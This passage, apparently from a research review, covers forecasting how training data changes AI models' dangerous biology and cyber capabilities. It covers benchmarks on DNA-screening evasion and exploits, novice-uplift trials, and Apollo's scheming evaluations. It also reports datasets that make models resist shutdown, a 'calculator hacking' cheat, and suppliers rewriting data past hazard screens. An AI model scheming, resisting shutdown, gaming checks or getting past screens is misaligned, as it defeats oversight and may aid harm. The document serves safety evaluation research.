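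| MBCT | Molecular biology | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | Experts, under 33 |
| VCT, text only | Virology troubleshooting | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | Experts, 21.1 |
| HPCT | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0 (Beam) | Experts, under 31 |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems, answered in free text | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | Experts, under 14 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | Planning DNA fragments with software | 100 (three models) | – |
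| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | Getting past checks on DNA orders | 46.2 (Kimi K3) | – |
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 100 (GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 42.4 (GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.3 |

The leading models are well past expert level on written biology tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can also outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

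Evaluations further from the text also tend to have fewer items, which makes uplift harder to measure. The text-only VCT has 107 questions. For two models that each get about half right, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, compared with 3.9 on WMDP's biology questions. Each ABC-Bench task has ten DNA sequences, which gives a margin of more than 40 points at similar scores. Reflection AI ran every test three times, but that averages out variation between a model's runs without adding new questions. Comparing one pair of models on VCT or ABC-Bench therefore couldn't confirm a forecast of a five-point uplift, even if the forecast were exactly right.

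### WMDP as a target

WMDP is the easiest of these tests to forecast, but a rise in its score doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned hazardous facts.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, with no knowledge of biology at all. The three models they used to screen out guessable questions got between 50% and 55% right from the answer options alone. The researchers call the 405 questions that all three got right, 32% of the test, shortcut questions, and the other 868 robust questions. The table shows how filtering affected the scores on each kind. (The scores on robust questions differ slightly from those reported earlier because they come from a separate evaluation.)

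| Model | All questions (%) | Shortcut questions (%) | Robust questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Difference | 12.9 | 24.2 | 8.5 |

The shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for more than half of the drop. Perhaps a model needs some familiarity with biology to spot the odd option out, or these questions cover more common facts. Either way, the forecast drop for the whole test would be about 50% larger than for the robust questions. A developer who fitted a curve to the full score would partly be forecasting how well the model learns to guess, so it makes sense to forecast the two groups separately.

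The format of the test can also change which model looks more dangerous. On the robust questions, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 52.4%, nine points more than O'Brien's unfiltered model, but both scored about 36% on the completion version. Of two safety techniques, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more, and filtering lowered the completion score more. If a planned addition includes exam-style text, it could raise the multiple-choice score a lot even if the model recalls no more facts than before.

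A third problem is that a model may be able to look up facts it didn't learn in training. O'Brien's group took 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazard-related biology and had a language model write a multiple-choice question from each. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract with the question, so they could use facts they lacked. A forecast of a model's score from memory is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with a search tool. This matters less for danger because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. But the model may still help a novice understand it.

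False rewrites of hazardous papers often raised the score, probably by making the models better at guessing, and this is the most awkward finding for forecasting. O'Brien and colleagues mixed two kinds of rewrite into the annealing data. One changed the names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other kept each paper's subject but replaced the facts about it with garbled high-school cell biology.

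A developer could measure this effect by adding a placebo to the running example's paired design, a mixture in which false rewrites replace the life-science papers. If the rewrites raise the WMDP score by three points and the real papers raise it by four, most of the uplift doesn't come from factual knowledge. At the training speed reported in *Olmo 3*, three runs of 5 billion tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 540 GPU-hours. The comparison is imperfect because false statements can also make the model answer some questions wrongly, which would make the real papers look more informative than they are. The subtler rewrites also kept common knowledge intact, so they were not entirely false.

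Many cybersecurity tests have a related weakness because they use real software flaws that researchers have since described in public, so a model may have read the solution. Because of this concern, OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on two new benchmarks, including a version of ExploitBench for June to August 2026. If a planned addition to the data mixture contains reports on old software flaws, a forecast based on old tests will probably overestimate how much better the model becomes at exploiting new flaws.

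### Gains that a search for hazardous text would miss

A hazard classifier flags text about the dangerous subject, but a model can learn much of what an agentic evaluation requires from harmless text. To turn a software flaw into a working attack, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run it, interpret the errors and try again, all of which it can learn from ordinary programming data. Adding a lot of code to the mixture could therefore raise ExploitGym scores even if a classifier would flag none of it.

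Programming skill also matters in biology evaluations. In the fragment-design task, a model writes code to divide a DNA sequence into pieces, and a program checks the result. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts that Reflection AI scored, and one of the five failures was a refusal. Reflection AI left out two more attempts because Beam kept calling its tools with incorrect arguments until time ran out. Training on more biology papers would not have helped with the refusal or the timeouts, but more training on tool use might well have prevented the timeouts.

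There is little direct evidence on the effect of benign data. Meta's Code World Model specialises in programming, yet it scored roughly as well as human experts on VCT and HPCT, though no better than other open models. Meta has no matching model trained without the extra code, so we can't tell whether the code improved its virology. In Liu and colleagues' midtraining experiments, a mix with 20% code slightly worsened the model's loss on science questions. Code probably helps most with the parts of a biology task that involve planning and software, and it may slightly weaken recall of facts.

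The effect of new facts on an agentic score also depends on the model's other skills. Suppose a task has *m* steps that require biology, the model gets each of them right with probability *k*, and it gets everything else right with probability *q*. If these are independent, its success rate is

$$S=k^{m}\times q$$

Let the task have three biology steps, and suppose the life-science papers raise *k* from 0.8 to 0.9.

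| Probability of getting everything else right | Success without the papers | Success with the papers | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 7.3% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 25.6% | 36.5% | 10.9 |
| 0.9 | 46.1% | 65.6% | 19.5 |

The same papers add 2 points to a weak agent's score and almost 20 points to a strong one's. A developer who measured the effect on a weak agent would badly underestimate it for a strong one, even with a perfect estimate of what a model learns from the papers.

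Post-training is the main reason why *q* is hard to know in advance. Beam's reinforcement learning included more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and its scores were still rising with no sign of a plateau. OpenAI describes the same kind of training as teaching models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The definition of a mixture's uplift holds post-training constant but doesn't specify the amount. If the company extends its reinforcement learning after making the forecast, the uplift from the papers changes.

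Test conditions also change the score. Reflection AI let each agent in the screening-evasion task send up to 1,000 messages over two and a half hours, with a web search tool. Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best of three attempts on each sequence averaged 51.6%. A determined user can try more than once, so the higher figure may be more relevant. The gap of almost 24 points comes from scoring the best attempt instead of the average, not from training data, and it is probably larger than any uplift from a 4% addition.

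### Trials with people

Human uplift trials are the evaluations least directly tied to the training data, because their results also depend on what a person asks the model and whether that person can use the answer.

A model's own score is a fair guide to how much it helps people when their task is a written exam. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet. Average scores were higher with models, rising from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on HPCT. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On a long-form virology test, however, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a clear difference.

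The results were very different for laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three tasks that simulate part of the work of producing a virus, which was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them.

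The researchers chose these models for their results on VCT, ProtocolQA and similar tests, so the trial also checked whether such results carry over to a laboratory. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27.0% with the models and 12.0% without. They overestimated both figures and expected a large gap that didn't appear.

The participants' records suggest several reasons. For one task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. About 40% of the people with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success. Most of these obstacles would remain even if a developer added more virology papers to the training data.

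The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the group without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate is that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger.

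A smaller trial on Beam shows how hard it is to measure human uplift. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Both models score above experts on VCT and HPCT, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That is plausible, but nobody in the trial worked without a model, and with ten people per group, the true share of Beam users who would score above zero could be as high as 45%. A trial this noisy would not detect the effect of one dataset.

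### Using one evaluation to forecast another

A developer could still try to forecast a more dangerous skill in two stages, first predicting an exam score from the data and then predicting the skill from that score. This works only if exam scores predict the skill.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare test of such a link. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities that scheming seems to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know, as an early warning. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. To check whether results on the first set predicted results on the second, it ran 22 models 100 times on every test.

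The predictive power ranged from low to medium. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model received. Scores on the easy versions were somewhat useful, while those on the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks. The model is told about the filter in the easy version, but in the hard version it has to notice for itself that something is altering its output, and even very capable models often failed to check. Scores on such a test can stay near zero while the ability it is meant to predict keeps growing.

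Apollo Research also looked for alarm thresholds, scores on the early tests below which no model would exceed a given score on the scheming tests. The thresholds that missed few models were often almost trivial, such as a low threshold on the early tests paired with a scheming score above 85%. Apollo chose the thresholds in hindsight, which made the results look better than a real forecast would have. It recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

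This is only weak evidence about biology exams. Apollo Research calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper, and its scheming tests partly measure a model's willingness to scheme, which knowledge wouldn't predict. Knowledge of virology facts is probably more closely linked to skill at virology troubleshooting. But the finding that an early indicator is most useful when current models already succeed on some of it applies to both kinds of test. A test gives no early warning if a small proxy model scores zero on it.

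There is a good case for keeping knowledge tests as early indicators, because they cost little to run and a model that fails them is unlikely to give much expert help from memory. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on VCT within a year, as its biological knowledge grew along with its general capabilities. Claude also seems to have become more helpful to people. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's own tests, participants in a virology trial made an average of 6.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 4.3 errors with the newer Mythos Preview.

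Vaccaro and colleagues propose to make this connection quantitative. Trials with people take months, while new models appear much more often, so they suggest forecasting human uplift from benchmark scores:

$$U_{\text{human}}\sim\beta_1B_1+\beta_2B_2+\dots+\beta_nB_n$$

Here $U_{\text{human}}$ is the human uplift ratio, the $B_i$ are benchmark scores, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ come from past trials. A developer would use the formula for minor updates and run a new trial when the forecast exceeds a set limit. Different dangers would need different benchmarks, such as biology exams for biological weapons and programming tests for cyberattacks.

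Vaccaro's group hasn't fitted the formula, but the trials it lists give some idea of how well the formula would predict uplift. In one Anthropic trial on planning how to acquire biological weapons, the ratio was 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. In another, on reconstructing a virus, it was 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Within each trial, stronger models helped more, as the proposal assumes.

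Agreement between trials is poor. An earlier trial of Sonnet 3.7 on acquisition plans gave a ratio of 2.1, while the later one gave 1.5. The model's benchmark scores were the same both times, so no formula based on them could explain the difference. The list also contains only nine ratios, seven of them from four Claude models, far too few to estimate several coefficients.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want evidence that performance on safe stand-in tasks predicts performance on the dangerous ones. They suggest rating how similar two tasks are and then estimating the probability that one is a valid substitute for the other. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%, but they invented the coefficients for illustration, and real values could come only from trials on pairs of tasks. With the invented coefficients, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have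 a 68% chance of being valid substitutes.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't be enough to forecast uplift from data. When one model generation replaces another, biology knowledge, reasoning and tool use all improve together, so any of them can indicate the rest. Adding life-science papers mainly improves biology knowledge. Suppose that across past generations, the uplift ratio rose by 0.05 for every point gained on a biology exam. A formula fitted to those generations would predict a rise of 0.1 if the papers added two points, although much of the earlier increase probably came from better reasoning and tool use. Adding a lot of code could cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because it might make the model more helpful to an attacker without changing its biology exam score.

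## How would one test whether the forecasts are right, and has anyone done so?

No one has yet tested Vaccaro and colleagues' formula for human uplift against a new trial, and most methods for forecasting a mixture's uplift are similarly untested. How much a test proves depends on what the forecaster knew when making the prediction.

A close fit to runs the researcher has already seen is the weakest evidence that a forecasting method works. Que and colleagues' law for continued pretraining explained about 98% of the variation in domain loss, but they had chosen its constants to match those losses. A harder test is to fit the method to some finished runs and predict the held-out ones. *DataDecide* is a good template for this test because anyone can download its models and try a new method on them. But the held-out results already exist, so a researcher can try ten versions of a method and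 report the best one. Recording the forecast before the target run prevents this, provided the record also specifies how the forecast will be scored.

A method that does well on past data can still forecast poorly. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 existing models and used the results to help choose one. It forecast that the best agents would solve 66% of Cybench's hacking puzzles by January 2026. The actual figure for 2025 was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Apollo had warned that its method ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

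### Recorded forecasts so far

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how a planned addition to the training data would change a dangerous-capability score, recorded before training and then compared with the result. People have recorded forecasts of dangerous capabilities, but these don't address training data. The recorded forecasts of training runs don't cover dangerous capabilities.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have mostly been too low. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were a score of 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*,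 experts expected certain risk-increasing capabilities to arrive around 2030, but models reached some of them within months.

People who forecast the results of the laboratory trial with novices erred in the other direction, expecting the models to help far more than they measurably did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology, so knowing the subject may not be enough to forecast well.

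Recorded forecasts of loss have done much better. In *About Delphi*, Marin, a team that trains open models, describes forecasting the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching another run, which finished with a slightly lower loss. At a loss of 2.00, a 0.2% error is 0.004, which changes a test score by at most about 0.6 points on the sigmoid used earlier to convert loss to accuracy. That would be precise enough for a hazard forecast. But these forecasts extrapolated to more compute, which is a different problem from predicting the effect of a change in data mixture.

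*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) recorded forecasts of when small language models trained on an artificial language would learn a very simple capability, copying a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The warning sign was an internal mechanism that forms shortly before this skill. After calibrating on 30 models, Howe fixed a rule that predicted a 300-step range of training in which the skill would appear. The skill appeared within that range in all ten models with a new design and in nine of ten trained on a new language.

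Howe also trained control models that could not learn the skill, for example because their text contained no repetition, and none of them set off the alarm. But in a language where the early mechanism was useful for another purpose, all ten models that could not learn the skill set it off. A test without such controls would have missed these false alarms. A stricter alarm that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms. The method can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, because the alarm appears only once the run is under way.

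Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published a similar test for the behaviour of a finished model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 answer past ChatGPT conversations and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways after release. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the release. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, but they beat that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted and 35.2 observed. This was an easier problem than forecasting from training data, since the model already existed.

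### Predicting behaviour from fine-tuning data

Several studies from 2026 predict how data will affect a model before training on it. They concern fine-tuning, which uses far less text than midtraining, and they predict behaviour, such as whether a model complies with harmful requests.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate the effect of training by changing the model's internal activity. They run each training example through the untrained model, record the activity at the last token and average it over the dataset. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions:

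$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h$$

Here $a$ is the normal activity in a layer, $\bar h$ is the dataset's average and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from Qwen3-14B on four datasets that contain no openly harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
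| Instructions with safety topics | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The forecast direction is right in all four rows, whereas adding a random vector instead led to an incorrect forecast of a fall to 35.68%. The forecast sizes are much less accurate. In the first row, the forecast rise was 11.35 points and the actual rise was 4.10. Across the four rows, the forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

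The forecasts also depended on the strength $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and selected "the best result", so the forecasts were not blind. For the first row, a strength of 1 gives 46.90% and 2 gives 52.10%. A strength of 3 gives 1.10%, because too large a value makes the model produce nonsense.

In a second experiment, the datasets secretly shifted a model's preferences. Keyword searches of the data found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when it read the data. The new method forecast that the model would name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 22.0% of the time after training, up from 9.4% before, but the actual rate was 98.4%. The method also forecast that the rate of naming New York City as its favourite place would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but it fell to 3.4%.

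The method could hardly forecast a WMDP score. Adding an average to a model's activity may bring out a tendency it already has, but an average over 480,000 papers can't contain the individual facts that the model would learn from them. These datasets also consisted entirely of the kind of example under study, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures with ordinary data to be harder to predict. The running example is such a mixture, with perhaps 1% of its papers hazardous.

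*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. If a group of features appears more in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, they predict that training will strengthen it. They tested this by comparing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers before and after training on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs.

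Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* highlights an $R^2$ of 0.9 between predicted and actual changes. This is a squared correlation, so it shows that the groups of features with larger predicted changes also changed more, but it would be just as high if every predicted change were three times too large. The result also comes from a single dataset, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on another one. For behaviour tied to one type of prompt, the $R^2$ was only 0.58, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute partly to how rare such prompts are, often around 0.1% of the data. The hazardous papers in the running example are rarer still, at 0.04% of the mixture.

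The method also relies on a contrast between preferred and rejected responses, which pretraining text lacks, since a virology paper doesn't come with a rejected version. Bhalla and colleagues add that preference training can hardly teach a behaviour the model almost never shows beforehand, whereas the concern with life-science papers is that they will teach new facts. Goodfire plans to extend the method to midtraining but has not yet reported results.

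Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether people and language models can audit a whole dataset by reading it. They searched automatically for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours. One contained everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The auditors had to choose which of the eight behaviours a dataset would cause. On 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours.

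A better baseline makes these results less impressive. About 67% of the 64 datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who always gave that answer would probably have beaten the researchers. In 57% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol named the behaviour that the search had targeted, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". Across the full collection, three versions of GPT-5.6 all missed the targeted behaviour in 20% of the datasets. The auditors also knew that every dataset caused some behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often they would raise a false alarm. Some of the effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, which is a reason to train more than one model on each dataset.

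Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the best-designed of these tests in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets, including harmless ones, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. In their method, a language model reads a dataset and rates how consistently the dataset encourages a given misbehaviour and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour usually increases and how often the target model already shows it. They then made predictions for the five most capable models on datasets the method had not seen.

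Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the 426 test cases. The method's Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better, was 0.134. Always giving a probability of 22% would have scored 0.172, so the method removed about a fifth of that error. Given one case with an increase and one without, the method assigned a higher probability to the case with the increase 80% of the time. Leading language models that simply answered a prompt did so between 48% and 65% of the time. The method predicts held-out runs with real skill, but with five models and 16 misbehaviours, each dataset can supply up to 80 cases, so the 426 cases could come from as few as six datasets.

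Chen and colleagues caution that they studied only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When they mixed bad examples into real data, the smallest nonzero share they used was 10%, or 250 times the share of hazardous papers in the running example. It can also be enough to recognise the data's general attitude when forecasting misbehaviour, but forecasting a biology score depends on which facts the data contains and which the model already knows.

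### A test for hazard forecasts

A proper test would combine the best parts of these designs. It would use added texts that nobody used to develop the forecasting method, such as virology papers, cell-culture manuals, malware reports and ordinary code. Some should be benign controls, such as crop genetics papers or legal texts. Testers can use these to detect false alarms and to measure how much scores drift when the added text is harmless. Chen and colleagues counted an increase in misbehaviour only if it exceeded this drift.

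For each addition, the testers would train models with and without it from the same checkpoint, using at least three random seeds, and give them all the same post-training. The forecaster could use the text, classifier scores, proxy runs and attribution scores, but not results from the target models. Before training started, the forecaster would deposit the predictions with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that commits the forecaster to the predictions without revealing them.

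Each prediction should include an interval for the uplift and a probability that it will exceed some size, for example three points on WMDP's biology questions. Testers can then measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. The Brier score tests the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the forecast probability for addition $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the uplift reached three points and 0 if it didn't.

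The most important measure is the share of real increases that the forecaster missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar imbalance between misses and false alarms in research on forecasting whether a model will memorise a given text. A miss means training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run. The invented results below show how the other two scores can look good even when the forecaster misses a real increase.

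| Addition | 90% interval (points) | Probability of at least 3 points | Measured uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2 to 8 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Cell-culture manuals | −1 to 2 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Crop genetics | −1 to 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Legal texts | −1 to 1 | 0.02 | −0.3 |

Three of the four intervals contain the result, the Brier score is 0.21, and the forecaster missed one of the two increases. If the testers add 20 more collections like the legal texts, all correctly forecast, coverage rises to 96% and the Brier score improves to 0.04, but the forecaster has still missed half of the increases. A forecaster could avoid missing any increase by raising an alarm about every addition, so the testers must also report the false-alarm rate on benign additions. They should also include a no-change forecast for comparison, given how well it did against Williams and colleagues.

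### How many questions and how many additions?

Suppose an addition truly raises the biology score by three points. On 1,273 questions, with both models getting about half right, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{1273}}\approx0.020$$

or two percentage points. The effect is only 1.5 standard errors, so a single pair of models would show a statistically significant rise about one time in three. Comparing the models question by question helps. If they differ in whether they are right on 20% of the questions, the standard error falls to 1.25 points and the chance of detection rises to about two in three. To detect the rise 80% of the time, the testers would need about 1,700 questions with this comparison and 4,400 without it.

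Noise also creates false increases. With a standard error of two points, about 6.5% of harmless additions would appear to raise the score by at least three points. Among 60 harmless additions, that is about four false increases, each of which would count as a miss for a forecaster who had correctly predicted no effect. Averaging over several seeds would remove most of them.

The number of additions is a bigger problem. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts all of 60 independent increases. The highest true miss rate $p$ that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

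$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05\qquad p\approx0.049$$

A method that misses one dangerous increase in 20 could still have a perfect record over 60 of them. Under the rule of three, if a test finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about three divided by the number of cases.

| Independent increases, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
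| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The published evidence is closer to the top of this table. In its summary of research on filtering dangerous data, the Center for AI Safety names two studies, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Anthropic. Each removed hazardous text from pretraining data and compared the WMDP scores of language models trained with and without it, but neither tested a recorded forecast of the effect. Even if a method had correctly predicted both effects in advance, its true miss rate could be as high as 78%.

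Someone could also test a forecaster on other controlled pretraining runs by sharing the training data and withholding the results, although these runs measure different things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. More text about well-behaved AI lowered a misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

The increases also have to be independent. Training ten models on the same virology papers mostly tests the same prediction ten times, so it provides much less evidence than training each model on a different addition to the data.

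### Obstacles

The test would take a large but feasible amount of compute. If a quarter of the additions raise the score by at least three points, the testers need 240 additions to get 60 such increases. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for a phase of 50 billion tokens, with three seeds per addition, would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours in total, even if all the additions share the same control runs. *DataDecide* used about 820,000 GPU-hours. Runs of 5 billion tokens would reduce the total to about 130,000, but they would test only forecasts for short runs of a small model.

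Outsiders can't do the test on the largest models because developers keep their data mixtures and hazard filters secret. Developers have commercial reasons to hide the mixtures, and publishing a filter helps people evade it. A trusted assessor could see both and publish only the scores. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside assessments of training runs should become a standard part of AI safety. Such assessments would be well suited to recording forecasts and checking them later.

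The test data is hazardous, because a public list of datasets with their measured effects on biology scores would show people who want to build a dangerous model what to train on. Testers could release a harmless version of the data, perhaps using medical knowledge as Rathi and Radford did, and restrict access to the hazardous version. They would still need to check that a method that is accurate on medicine is also accurate on virology.

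Successful forecasts are also more likely to be published. Howe counters this bias by listing every failed prediction, including four that met conditions for abandoning part of the work. Registering the full set of additions in advance would counter it in hazard forecasts. A subtler selection bias arises when a developer rejects every addition with a high forecast. It would have to train small test models on some of the rejected data to learn which of those forecasts were false alarms.

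Finally, people who supply data may adapt to the screen. Ye and colleagues optimised many of their datasets against a fairly cheap language model, and a fifth of the collection still fooled all three versions of GPT-5.6. A supplier paid for accepted data could rewrite a rejected collection until it passes, even without meaning harm. Laboratory facts are probably harder to hide than a behavioural quirk, because the text has to convey them, but a paraphrase may be enough to lower a classifier's score. A test using only data collected before the screen existed would therefore overestimate how well the screen works afterwards. Some of the held-out additions should come from a team that knows the forecasting method and tries to get hazardous text past it.

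## What decision to train can rest on such a forecast?

A forecast with no track record can still be useful if being wrong would not be disastrous. A developer can reasonably use one to decide which extra tests to run on a trained model. Using one to skip tests is much riskier, because the argument that the model is safe then depends partly on the forecast.

### The premises of an inability claim

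METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, sets out much of the reasoning behind inability claims in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- Threat: to cause the harm, an attacker would need the model to do a certain job, such as guiding a novice through the production of a virus.
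- Prerequisite: a model that can't do the test tasks can't do that job.
- Failure: the model fails the test tasks even when testers try as hard as an attacker would, with fine-tuning, good prompts and tools.
- Continuity: the model that people will use is no more capable than the one the testers examined.

Testing the failure premise requires a model that doesn't refuse, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that even tests of such a model give only a lower bound on the risk, because testers can't be sure they have drawn out everything it can do.

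New training data breaks the continuity premise. Repeating the tests on the new model would repair the argument. A forecast is an attempt to repair it without those tests, and for that it has to satisfy

$$\hat S_0+\hat U_k+e<T_k$$

where $\hat S_0$ is the expected score without the papers, $\hat U_k$ the forecast uplift, $e$ a margin for the error in both, and $T_k$ the score at which the developer would no longer claim inability. Suppose the model would score 52% on the biology questions without the papers, the forecast uplift is 3 points, the margin is 6 and the alarm score is 60%. The sum is 61, so the claim fails, although the best estimate of 55% is well below the alarm.

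Training on the papers could also undermine the prerequisite premise, and no forecast of a test score would reveal that. Suppose the tests measure how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory protocols, and one of the papers contains a complete protocol for a dangerous virus. A model that memorised the paper could recite the protocol to anyone who asked, even if it was still bad at finding mistakes. The threat premise is about attackers, so the data doesn't affect it.

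### Extra tests or skipped tests

Testers can catch an increase in dangerous capability that the forecast missed if every model still gets the standard evaluation and a high forecast only adds tests. If the developer skips the evaluation because the forecast is low, the model is released without anyone noticing the increase.

A low forecast is less reassuring the higher the method's miss rate, which is the share of real threshold crossings it fails to flag. Suppose 5% of additions push a model past its threshold, and the method raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If it misses 20% of real crossings, a low forecast cuts the risk from 5% to 1.2%. With a miss rate of 78%, which the published evidence can't rule out, the risk would fall only to 4.4%.

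An example with invented costs shows what this means for the decision. A standard evaluation costs \$1 million and catches 90% of the models that have crossed the threshold. A deeper follow-up costs another \$1 million and raises that to 98%. Releasing a model that has crossed unnoticed costs \$200 million. With a miss rate of $m$, the probability of an alarm is

$$a=0.05(1-m)+0.95\times0.10$$

and the expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

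$$\text{skip tests after a low forecast}=a+200\times0.05\,[\,m+0.10(1-m)\,]$$

$$\text{add tests after a high forecast}=1+a+200\times0.05\,[\,0.10m+0.02(1-m)\,]$$

A developer who ignores the forecast and always runs the standard evaluation expects to pay \$2.00 million, half for the evaluation and half for the crossings it misses.
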